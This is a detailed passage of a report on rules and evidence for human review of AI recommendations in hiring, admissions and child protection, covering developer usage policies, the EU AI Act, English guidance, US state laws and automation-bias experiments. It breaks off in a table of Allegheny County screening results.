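All four companies can act against a customer who breaks the rules. Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use of its products. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compares the new policy with the 2025 version and finds that Anthropic used to act when it learned of a violation but may now act when it suspects one. Anthropic can warn a customer, limit their use or end their access. OpenAI may also withdraw access, and customers can appeal. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes a mix of automated systems and human review for detecting misuse. Microsoft may cut customers off at its sole discretion. None of the four policies gives an example of a customer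 who lost access for skipping human review, or figures on how often that happens.

The developer would struggle to detect this breach because it sees, at most, what goes into the model and what comes out. It might notice a customer submitting 10,000 CVs with an instruction to reject the weakest 9,000, but it cannot see whether a recruiter then opened those 9,000 files, because that happens in the employer's own software. An employer that reviews every case properly could send the same requests as one that reviews none.

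Acting on suspicion helps a little, and so does a right to request information. Anthropic's terms for schools require the customer to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about compliance, and a school that keeps no record of its reviews would struggle to answer such a request. But Anthropic needs a reason to ask, and the same terms make the school responsible for judging where human review is appropriate.

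The terms still have practical uses. A software vendor that could lose access to its model overnight has a good reason to build a review step into its product, and a compliance officer can point to the contract when a manager wants to remove that step. But a rejected applicant is not a party to the contract and normally cannot enforce it, so an applicant who suspects that nobody read their file usually has to rely on legislation.

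### The EU AI Act

In education, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers tools that determine admission or the level of education someone should receive, evaluate learning outcomes, or monitor exams for cheating. In employment, it covers tools used to place targeted job advertisements, filter applications and evaluate candidates, as well as those used in decisions about promotion, dismissal and performance. It also covers tools that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to reduce or withdraw them.

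A risk score for child-protection referrals doesn't clearly fit this list. A score that determines which families get help might count as deciding eligibility for a service, but one that determines whom to investigate is harder to describe that way. The Act separately lists tools that police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, so the same estimate of danger to a child could be clearly high-risk when police use it but open to dispute when social workers do.

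Article 14 concerns the tool's design and mainly binds the developer, which the Act calls the provider. People must be able to oversee the tool effectively while it is in use. The developer has to build in the means of doing so or specify measures for the deployer to take. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the tool must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions;
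- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the tool gives recommendations;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
- interrupt it safely.

Article 14 mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual for a law, but it places only a modest duty on the developer. The developer must enable reviewers to stay aware of the tendency, and might argue that a warning on the dashboard does this. The article does not require the developer to show that reviewers resist a wrong recommendation. It requires two people to confirm a result separately only when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, so a CV ranker does not need a second reviewer.

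Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces this wording from the consolidated text of July 2026. The Act does not define "support", but a trained recruiter with full authority and 400 files to review by Friday arguably lacks it.

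The deployer also has to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the tool and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must tell workers and their representatives when it uses such a system in the workplace, and tell people when they are subject to AI-assisted decisions. Public authorities must also register their use.

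The logs record what the tool did but may contain little about the reviewer. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many teams point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends instead having evidence of a named reviewer, what they may decide, what triggers an intervention, where a case goes next and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. This is advice on proving compliance, and the Act does not require such a file.

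Neither article requires a person to approve every decision. A company could assign a competent employee to monitor a ranking tool, check samples and switch it off if something went wrong, while the tool kept rejecting people automatically. This arrangement could satisfy article 26 and still breach the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions. In the EU, the GDPR is the main reason to review each case, and the AI Act adds requirements for the tool and the people who oversee it.

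The GDPR is also the law that applies now. The high-risk duties in the AI Act were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation 2026/1744, published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. It came into force three days later, before the old deadline. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator, gives the new date for the listed uses as 2 December 2027.

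Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system already on the market before that date comes under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer that buys a CV ranker in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without taking on the article 26 duties, unless someone substantially modifies it. Vendors that build on language models often change the model, and there will probably be disputes about whether switching to a newer one counts as a substantial modification.

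### Guidance for schools, social workers and admissions staff

Unlike AI law, professional guidance in England usually gives a decision to a particular person, who remains responsible for it whatever software they use.

*Keeping children safe in education*, the Department for Education's statutory guidance, is the main document for schools and colleges, which must have regard to it. Each school has a designated safeguarding lead, a senior member of staff responsible for child protection and for understanding the school's filtering and monitoring systems. Those systems may flag a pupil who types something about self-harm. The guidance has no separate procedure for an AI flag, so staff should treat it like any other concern, by acting immediately and normally speaking to the safeguarding lead. Staff should record concerns, discussions and decisions in writing, with the reasons. These notes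 record human judgement better than the AI Act's logs do, because they include the reasons for deciding to do nothing.

The department's product safety standards for generative AI, first published as "expectations" in January 2025, are for both schools and the companies that supply them. A product should filter harmful content, log what pupils do and alert a supervisor when a pupil looks for something harmful. The standards mostly concern what a chatbot shows to children, and they offer little guidance for a school that uses AI to rank sixth-form applicants. They also include no test of whether the supervisor assesses an alert properly.

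The rule about who decides is firmer for council social workers. Under *Working Together to Safeguard Children* (2023), the government's statutory guidance on child protection, a local authority social worker should decide on the next steps within one working day of receiving a referral. A tool may inform that decision, but a council that let software close referrals would be departing from the guidance. Social Work England, the profession's regulator, also requires social workers to draw on a range of sources when they assess risk and to record how they reach their decisions. Recording only "low score, no further action" would meet neither requirement. These rules apply to social workers personally, and a serious breach can put their registration at risk.

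University admissions codes are much vaguer. The *Fair admissions code of practice* (2022), from Universities UK and GuildHE, which represent UK universities and colleges, commits institutions that sign it to fair and transparent admissions. It predates ChatGPT and does not require a person to review an AI score. In the US, the National Association for College Admission Counseling added a section on AI to its ethics guide in 2025, urging colleges to use AI in line with transparency, integrity, fairness and respect for students' dignity. A university could cite those values to justify keeping two human readers or replacing one with a model that isn't affected by fatigue. For an admissions office outside the EU, the most precise duty to review may well be in the developer's contract.

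### State law in the US

State laws on automated hiring and admissions mostly require employers and colleges to notify people, keep records and avoid discrimination. The laws that mention human review tend to exempt organizations that use it from some other duty.

California's privacy rules on automated decision-making technology do not apply to a business that gives a capable person a real part in the decision. From January 2027, a covered business must notify people before it uses the tool, explain the logic on request and generally let people opt out. It need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human reviewer.

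Another exception covers hiring and admissions. A business need not offer the opt-out if it uses the tool solely to assess how well someone would perform in the job or course, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A company could therefore reject applicants automatically without offering an opt-out or a human appeal under these rules. The rules apply only to businesses above certain sizes, so they don't cover public universities or most private non-profit ones.

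Since 1 October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have made clear that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated tools. They also require employers to keep the related data for four years. They do not require anyone to review a tool's recommendations, so an employer without reviewers could comply if its tool did not discriminate. Careful review would not necessarily prevent liability if the final decisions were discriminatory.

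Illinois takes a similar approach. Since 1 January 2026, employers there may not use AI in hiring, promotion or discipline in a way that results in discrimination against a protected group, and they must notify workers and applicants that they use it. An older law on AI analysis of video interviews requires employers to explain the technology and get consent. An employer that relies solely on this analysis to choose who gets an in-person interview must also collect and report the race and ethnicity of those who do and do not get one. This gives employers a small reason to add a weak review, because they could claim that the reporting duty no longer applies if a manager looks quickly at the AI's choices.

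Colorado came closest to a general right to human review. Its 2024 AI law covered employment, education and essential government services, and required deployers to offer an appeal against an adverse decision, with human review if technically feasible. Because this review came only on appeal, nobody would have had to read a file before rejecting it. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026 to allow time for changes. Many published summaries describe the original version, so deployers in Colorado should check the current statute.

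### The duty to inquire

Even when a person plainly makes the decision, a UK public body may have a further duty to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock set out this duty in a 1976 case in the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Voters in Tameside, near Manchester, had elected a council that wanted to keep its grammar schools and planned to select pupils within a few months using school records, reports and interviews. The education secretary thought this unworkable and ordered the council to go ahead with the previous plan for comprehensive schools. The House of Lords ruled against the minister.

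The argument for applying this to AI starts from the fact that a score measures something narrower than what the official has to decide. Suppose a council's tool estimates the chance that a court will remove a child from home within two years, but a social worker has to decide whether the child needs protection now. The family moved to the area last month, so the council has almost no records about them and the score is low. A social worker who closes the case because of that score has arguably asked the wrong question, and has also failed to take an obvious step, such as calling the family's previous council. This is true even though the social worker had full authority to disagree with the tool.

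The duty could also apply to the council's choice of tool. Before relying on a score, a reasonable authority would presumably want to know what it predicts, how often it is wrong and whether anyone has tested it on families like those in the area. If the vendor refused to answer on grounds of commercial secrecy, that would be a reason for caution.

The closest support is a 2020 Court of Appeal ruling on a different duty. The case concerned South Wales Police's live facial recognition, which compared passers-by with a watchlist. Officers checked each match before acting on it, but the court still held that the force had breached its duty under equality law because it had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential. The court did not accept the officers' checks as a substitute for that inquiry, and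 observed that people also make mistakes. The equality duty is more demanding than *Tameside* on this point because it expressly requires public bodies to consider discrimination. The ruling therefore does not settle how far the general duty goes.

The main objection is that courts give public bodies wide freedom to decide how much to find out. In a 2014 case over where to rebury Richard III, the High Court said judges should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. A council that had read a validation study and trained its staff would probably pass that test, even if it could have done more. The argument is strongest where the public body made no inquiries. It does not help applicants to private employers, because *Tameside* applies only to bodies subject to judicial review, the procedure for challenging public decisions in court.

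### The rules by setting

The table covers duties that concern the review itself. Data protection law also applies in the UK and the EU, and rights to contest a decision are additional to these duties.

| Setting | Rule | Who is bound | What the reviewer must be able to do | Record required | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, hiring or public benefits, using Claude | Anthropic's policy | Anyone using the model for a listed recommendation | Evaluate the output and change it before the decision | None specified; must disclose AI use | 12 November 2026 |
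| The same, using another developer's model | Terms of OpenAI, Google or Microsoft | Customers and users | Not specified | None specified for the review | OpenAI: 20 November 2026; Google: December 2024 version; Microsoft: April 2025 version |
| Admissions, hiring or public benefits in the EU | AI Act, articles 14 and 26 | Developer (design); deployer (staffing and use) | Understand, interpret, disregard and override the output | Automatic logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027, later for some existing systems |
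| Schools in England | *Keeping children safe in education* | Schools and colleges | Assess the concern and refer it if necessary | Concerns, decisions and reasons, in writing | Now |
| Child protection in England | *Working Together* and Social Work England's standards | Councils; individual social workers | Decide the next steps within one working day, using a range of sources | How the social worker reached the decision | Now |
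| Decisions by UK public bodies | *Tameside* duty | Bodies subject to judicial review | Ask the right question and obtain the information needed to answer it | None fixed, but the body may have to show what it asked | Since 1976 |
| Hiring and admissions by businesses in California | Privacy rules | Businesses above certain sizes | To fall outside the rules: interpret the output, analyse it with other information and change the decision | Employers keep automated-decision data for four years under separate civil rights rules | 1 January 2027; civil rights rules, 1 October 2025 |
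| Hiring in Illinois | Human rights and video interview laws | Employers | No reviewer required | Race and ethnicity data if AI alone selects from video interviews | 1 January 2026; video law, 2020 |
| Hiring, education and essential services in Colorado | 2024 AI law, as passed | Deployers | Reconsider an adverse decision on appeal, if technically feasible | Impact assessments | Postponed in 2025 to 30 June 2026; check the current statute |

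## How far recruiters follow a tool's recommendations

Most rules on human review depend on a reviewer who will disagree with the tool when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this in hiring by inventing applicants, controlling what the tool recommends and counting how often people follow it. The results range from nearly always to barely more often than chance, and differences between the experiments help explain this range.

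### Biased advice about equally good candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to shortlist candidates for 16 jobs, ranging from nurse practitioner and sales engineer to housekeeper and usher. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and the CVs of five men, and then picked three of them to interview. Four of the men were qualified, with work histories that other people had rated as about equally good. Their names and society memberships indicated that two were White and that the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth man's CV suited a different job, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him.

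Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to pick two people from one group and one from the other. Participants had no advice in the first round. In the next three, they saw recommendations scripted by the researchers and presented as an AI's. Neutral recommendations included one candidate from each group. Moderately biased recommendations favoured one group about as strongly as three real language models had favoured White candidates when the researchers used them to rank CVs. Severely biased recommendations included both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

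The table gives the share of rounds in which White candidates came out ahead, in the tool's recommendations and in people's choices.

| Advice | High-status jobs: tool | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: tool | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Recommends only White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
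| Moderately favours the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Recommends only the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the tool's advice was moderately biased, participants' choices did not detectably differ from its recommendations. Participants resisted severely biased advice a little, but still followed it about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and about 85% for low-status ones. They followed advice that favoured Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates about as readily as advice that favoured White ones.

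A low opinion of the tool gave participants limited protection from its influence. Among those who rated the recommendations as poor, the preference for White candidates in high-status jobs still fell by 44.6% when the tool recommended only the other group. A manager who says "I don't take much notice of the score" may therefore believe it and still be influenced by the score. Neither hiring experience nor familiarity with AI helped to predict who would follow the recommendations.

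The four candidates in the simulation were equally qualified, so following the tool did not mean choosing a weaker one, and a participant who could not separate them might reasonably have used the recommendation to break the tie. The experiment therefore does not show that people would reject a clearly better candidate because a tool recommended someone else. The participants were online workers, paid $8.65 for about 25 minutes, who would never meet the people they chose or have to defend a choice to a colleague. Each also saw severely biased advice only once, whereas a recruiter who used such a tool for months would have more chance to notice the pattern.

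However, near-ties are common when hundreds of people apply for the same graduate job, and employers tend to use these tools in that situation. A bias that affects only near-ties could still determine a large share of the shortlist.

### Professionals who followed less but still passed on the bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with people who make such decisions for a living. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had more than 500 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They then trained models to predict the results. A "generic" model used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and a "fair" model left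 out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no tool, a third had the fair tool and a third had the generic tool. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose had done well. The researchers told those with a tool which kind it was, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

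These professionals gave the tool very little weight. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following it every time. But the researchers had no separate group of applicants on which to test the tool, so it may have looked more accurate than it was.

The generic tool's bias still affected the professionals' decisions. Without a tool, they tended to favour women. That tendency disappeared with the fair tool, and with the generic tool, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women. The generic tool also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants. Despite the warning, the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair tool than the generic one. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.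 The evidence supports that, but the professionals often ignored the tool, so they presumably passed on less of its bias than full automation would have.

German professionals also preferred German applicants and Italian professionals preferred Italians, and these biases affected their choices just as much with a tool as without one. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, Gaudeul and colleagues found that people saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and said they rarely learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

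People may rely on a tool most when they have little else to base a decision on. The participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, who followed the advice 90% of the time, were given candidates who were hard to tell apart. The professionals, who followed it only slightly more often than chance, could see differences between the applicants in age, education, income and interview score, and had just written down which of these they cared about. However, the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that this explains the gap.

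An experiment by Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, falls between the two. In it, 600 people recruited online acted as employers. Each scored four written applications from 1 to 10, saw the scores that OpenAI's GPT-4o had given and could then revise their own. They earned more if the applicant they ranked highest had done well in a maths task. GPT-4o gave lower scores than the employers did, and the employers' averages then moved roughly a quarter to a half of the way towards GPT-4o's. For one group of men, for example, the average fell from 6.58 to 5.88, while GPT-4o's average was 4.71.

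These revisions created a gender gap. The employers had at first given men and women almost the same average scores. Because GPT-4o marked the men lower, the men's averages ended up about half a point below the women's. The averages do not show whether the model was biased or had correctly judged the men's answers to be weaker. They also do not show how individual employers behaved, since a moderate average shift could come from a few who copied the model and many who ignored it.

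Most of the paper is about the 1,191 applicants, and it raises a problem that reviewers cannot correct, because they never see the people who decide not to apply. When GPT-4o alone would judge the applications, the share of women who chose to apply fell from 33.4% to 28.8%, and the share of men from 33.1% to 30.0%. When a person made the final decision with the model's advice, the falls were smaller and could have been due to chance. Promising a human reviewer may therefore affect who applies, whatever the reviewer later does.

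### Recruiters who can search beyond the list

In all three experiments, participants could choose only from the candidates in front of them. Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, can also search for people the tool did not suggest. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that these recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, the tool proposed 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could look through the list or skip it, and could then search the database by hand. Recruiters usually contacted about 20 people per vacancy. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender from them.

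The recruiters skipped the list for 37% of vacancies, rejecting the tool's help entirely rather than judging individual recommendations. The laboratory experiments did not allow this kind of override.

Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance by dividing the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means parity, and 0.8 means that women were four-fifths as likely as men to be contacted. If Jobindex had simply contacted the tool's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the tool's list and 0.85 for those who looked at it first. Among those who looked at it first, the ratio was 0.79 for candidates they picked from the list and 0.88 for candidates they found afterwards by hand.

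These recruiters did not copy the tool's imbalance the way Wilson's participants did. Among recruiters who used the list, the ratio became more balanced at each step, rising from 0.73 for the candidates they saw to 0.78 for those whose details they opened and 0.85 for those they contacted.

The claim that people and AI together did better than people alone is weaker, because recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry and how hard the job looked. If they skipped it more often for jobs in male-dominated fields, the ratio for those jobs would be lower with or without the list. There is slight evidence of this, as the tool's own top candidates were slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters used the list (0.71) than for all vacancies (0.70). The mix of jobs could therefore explain some of the difference between 0.81 and 0.85.

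Balance is also different from accuracy. Jobindex does not know whom the employers hired, so nobody can say whether the candidates the recruiters added were better than those they passed over. Kaya works for Jobindex. This gave the researchers unusually detailed data, but it is also a reason to want an outside replication.

### Better tools and less checking

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, one of the best-known experiments on what changes reliance, tested the effect of the tool's quality. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from a freelancing website, at an average of about $40 an hour, to assess 44 applications each for a software engineering job. They had to judge only whether each applicant's maths was good enough for an interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so there was a right answer for every applicant.

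Each recruiter worked either with no tool or with one that was correct about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time. Those with a tool knew how accurate it was, and all the recruiters practised with feedback on 12 applications before the 32 that counted.

Dell'Acqua's theory is that people check a tool's recommendation only when it seems worth the effort. Suppose that a recruiter can always find the right answer by reading an application properly, but makes that effort only if the risk of being wrong without it is above 10%. A recruiter who is 80% sure after seeing the tool's recommendation will read the application and decide correctly, while one who is 95% sure will skip the reading and be wrong in one decision in 20. A more accurate tool can therefore lead to worse decisions, unless it is so accurate that its errors hardly matter.

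The table adds the study's estimated effects to the average for recruiters without a tool.

| Accuracy of the tool alone | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the weaker 75% tool clearly paid more attention, spending about 50% longer on each application than those with the 85% tool, although they did not click on significantly more of the information. The effect on decisions is much less certain. Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters with the 75% tool outperformed those with the 85% tool, but the one-percentage-point difference in the share of correct decisions could easily be due to chance. The result approaches statistical significance (p-values of 0.05 and 0.06)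 only on a ten-point scale that also rewards recruiters for being confident when they are right.

The table also shows that recruiters with the 85% tool were right about 74% of the time. They would have done much better by accepting every recommendation, which fits the title less well. They spent less time on each application but still overruled the tool when it was right. The theory assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort gets the right answer, but recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time, so more effort would not necessarily have improved their decisions.

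Experienced recruiters were more inclined to depart from the tool's recommendations. They gained about three percentage points from the weakest tool, while less experienced colleagues gained almost nothing. With the near-perfect tool, experienced recruiters gained 11 points and less experienced ones gained 17. An employer that assigns its most experienced recruiters to review a very accurate tool may get more overrides than it wants.

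The newer experiment by Wilson and colleagues supports part of this, because participants who thought the recommendations were good tended to follow them more. But neither that study nor the two from 2026 varied how often the tool was right, so they do not show whether a more accurate tool can make the final decisions worse.

### Warnings, responsibility and ranked lists

Employers often respond to the risk of automation bias by telling staff that the tool makes mistakes or that the decision is theirs. *Check the box!* (2023) describes an experiment at the University of Graz in Austria that tested both. The 93 participants, nine in ten of them full-time students, used a dashboard to choose five out of ten applicants for each of two management jobs. The researchers built three errors into the ratings for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement,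 and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening an applicant's details from the overview.

One group received basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. A third group read that data protection law made participants responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their choices afterwards.

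The warning about errors led to more checking. In the first task, the warned group opened about 15 pages of detailed information on average, compared with 8 in the group with basic instructions. But the warned group did not choose significantly better applicants. They averaged 4.39 correct choices out of five in both tasks, while the basic group averaged 4.10 in the first and 4.46 in the second. The warned participants rated their own decisions more highly, so the warning appears to have raised confidence more than accuracy.

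Telling people they were responsible had no detectable effect on checking or accuracy. The participants may have felt responsible anyway, because people in an experiment expect someone to judge them. The result is still discouraging for an employer whose main safeguard is a line in its policy saying that the hiring manager remains accountable.

The researchers also had the dashboard show some participants a single percentage for each applicant and others separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Participants who saw the single percentage spent less time on the overview, but they did not check the details any less or choose worse applicants.

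These null results call for some caution because scores above four out of five left little room for improvement, and a sample of 93 could be too small to detect a small effect. Participants who opened more pages chose better applicants, but this may only be because careful people both read more and choose better.

The later experiments also found that knowing about a problem does little to prevent it. The generic tool influenced professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study as much as the fair one did, even though they knew it took account of gender and nationality. In the study by Wilson and colleagues, half of the participants first took an implicit association test, a sorting task used in employers' unconscious-bias training. Reaction times in the test can reveal the associations people make between groups and traits. Taking it first was associated with a shift of about 13% towards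 candidates who did not fit the racial stereotype for the job. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was.

The order in which a tool lists people affects which of them reviewers read about. Malin and colleagues (2024) gave participants dashboards with AI rankings, and participants looked more at applicants near the top. Those who spread their attention evenly tended to look at more information and make better choices. Participants who looked at none of the underlying information made the worst choices. Reminders about responsibility and the AI's shortcomings did not change the link between how participants searched and how well they chose.

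A reviewer can therefore follow a ranking without consciously accepting a recommendation. The ICO's manager who only glanced at the red candidates did much the same. An override rate calculated only from the files the manager opened would not show this.

### When following the tool is right

A reviewer who accepts a correct recommendation has done nothing wrong, and may have avoided a mistake of their own. Unlike automation bias, justified reliance means following a tool because there is good reason to think it is right in the case at hand. A form that records only "agreed" does not show which of the two occurred.

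The best-known evidence in favour of following a tool comes from a study of real hiring, *Discretion in Hiring* (2018). Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test recommended some applicants over others, but managers could hire whom they liked. Managers who overruled the test more often tended to hire people who left sooner, which suggests that they weren't overruling it because they knew something useful that the test had missed. Irlenbusch and colleagues summarise the study as showing that managers who overruled the recommendations tended to recruit less productive workers.

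This evidence is stronger than a laboratory result in one respect, because the managers were choosing people they would have to work with. It does not show that every override was a mistake, and how long someone stays is only one measure of a good hire. The test was also an older kind of tool than the language models that now read CVs. It was a well-tested questionnaire for routine work, so the finding may not apply to a manager who doubts an untested personality score.

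Some people reject a tool's advice even when it is better than their own judgement, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. Dell'Acqua cites evidence for it going back to the 1950s. In a 2015 paper, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still outperforms a person. Gaudeul and colleagues used the term to describe the professionals in their study, who ignored advice that would have earned them more.

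Recruiters may follow algorithms more than they say they do. Kaya and Bogers report that recruiters in a 2022 study by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux trusted a human expert's recommendation more than an AI's. Irlenbusch and colleagues note that in the same study, algorithmic recommendations influenced recruiters more than they admitted. Aversion to algorithms and automation bias can therefore exist in the same office, and even in the same person, who may distrust the tool and still shortlist the people it recommends.

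Following a tool can also reduce discrimination. Irlenbusch and colleagues describe experiments by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci on technology recruitment. Evaluators who could see applicants' names scored women lower than men, but the gap closed when they also saw an AI's scores. If these evaluators had ignored the AI to prove their independence, women would have been worse off.

More overrides do not always mean better review. Suppose a tool makes the right yes-or-no decision about 850 of 1,000 applicants, and a reviewer overrules it 200 times. The reviewer corrects 75 of the tool's 150 errors, but the other 125 overrides replace a right decision with a wrong one, so the number of correct decisions falls to 800. If all mistakes are equally serious, overriding helps only when more than half of the overrides are right.

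In hiring, wrongly rejecting a candidate often does more harm than holding an unnecessary interview. A reviewer who overrules the tool only in candidates' favour could therefore improve the process even if most of the candidates they put forward prove unsuitable. An employer should decide which mistakes it most wants reviewers to catch before it judges whether they override the tool too often or too rarely.

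### From an experiment to an HR department

In laboratory tasks, researchers can show that a recommendation caused a choice because they decide at random who sees which advice. They can also check the choice against a known right answer. An HR department usually cannot do either. If a manager and the tool favour the same candidate, the manager may have followed the tool or reached the same view independently, and the department never learns how the rejected candidates would have performed.

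The artificial features of these tasks do not all bias the results in the same direction. Participants had little reason to care about the applicants and knew nothing about the team the applicants would join. A real manager may know that the last three people with a certain qualification struggled in the job, or that the job description is out of date. That knowledge can justify an override. But managers can also mistake prejudice for knowledge, and Hoffman, Kahn and Li's results suggest that they are not good at telling the difference.

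People in experiments are probably also more alert than they would be at work, partly because the tools they were given made frequent mistakes. The dashboard in Graz misjudged three applicants in ten, and Dell'Acqua's weakest tool was wrong a quarter of the time. *Check the box!* cites earlier research in which people checked less after a system had worked for a long time without apparent error. In hiring, a tool can seem to work well for years because its wrongful rejections go unnoticed.

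The tasks were also short, though attention seemed to slip even within an hour. In the first half of the applications that counted, Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the weakest tool spent about 12 seconds longer on each one than recruiters with no tool. In the second half, they spent about 8 seconds longer. Their accuracy did not suffer, so they may have become more efficient instead. With only 32 applications, the experiment can't show how recruiters would work after reviewing 3,000.

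Most of the experiments also showed participants every candidate. Wilson and colleagues allowed four minutes for five CVs, which is hurried but long enough to look at all of them. A manager with 400 applications and a ranked list can stop after the first 40, which an experiment with five CVs cannot reproduce.

Field data such as Jobindex's cover real vacancies and normal workloads, but the recruiters could skip the tool, so it is hard to separate its effect from that of the kind of job they were filling. Jobindex's recruiters also specialise in finding candidates and can search the whole database, whereas a line manager who hires twice a year from a vendor's shortlist has less practice and can't search beyond that list.

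An HR department therefore cannot use any of these studies to predict how often its staff will agree with a tool. It can use them to predict that staff will rely on the tool most when candidates seem similar, when the tool has a good reputation and when the list is too long to finish. To measure how much the score changes its own reviewers' judgements, it could follow Irlenbusch and colleagues and have reviewers record a judgement on some files before and after they see the score.

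## When child-protection and police staff overrule a risk score

Child-protection agencies, unlike most employers, sometimes find out whether a reviewer was right to overrule a score, because someone may report a family again after the agency dismissed its case, and a child's injuries appear in hospital records. Two US counties have given researchers unusually good data. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault caused staff to see wrong scores for real families. In a Colorado county, researchers hid the score for randomly chosen families. Staff in both counties often departed from the score, and the evidence suggests they often had good reason. By contrast, Spanish police using a tool for domestic violence cases reportedly kept its rating about 95% of the time.

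### From a phone call to a default

Pennsylvania law requires an investigation whenever someone reports abuse that meets the state's definition. Allegheny County's call screeners can choose whether to recommend an investigation only for other reports, most of which concern neglect. These other reports made up 85% of the referrals that Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. Before running the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the screener looks up the family in the county's database, which covers earlier referrals and contact with the courts, the jail and other services. The tool scores every child in the home from 1 to 20, but the screener sees only the highest score. The software pre-selects an investigation for most scores of 18 or more, and dismissal for low scores in homes without young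 children. A supervisor reviews the screener's recommendation and makes the final decision.

Dismissing a high-risk referral requires a supervisor's explicit approval. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, a screener can send a low-risk referral for investigation without that approval. The county's own description mentions only supervisors overriding the defaults, so screeners may have more authority over low-risk referrals than it suggests. The low-risk default is newer than the high-risk one. It began in November 2018 for scores below 10 in homes where every child was over 11, and the county widened it a year later.

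The tool still appears to be in use, since the county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, described it in the present tense in October 2026. The page says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". That overstates what the model does, which is to predict whether a court will decide to remove the child.

### A fault that showed staff the wrong score

Until February 2019, some of the database queries that fed the tool returned zero when they should have returned a count or a "yes". The model could therefore score a family with a long history as if it had none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with scores the county had recalculated from corrected data. Most were the same or close, but some were far apart.

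Ethics boards would not let researchers show screeners false scores about children at risk, but the fault produced such scores and so created a natural experiment. Suppose two families both appear on screen with a 13, but one should have had a 19. If staff simply followed the tool, they would investigate both kinds of family equally often. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this on 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's launch. To study the wrong scores, they used the decisions made between August 2016 and December 2017.

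| What the screen showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | About 30% |
| Score of 11 to 15, but too low | Almost 60% |
| "Mandatory" investigation, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" investigation, shown in error | 57% |

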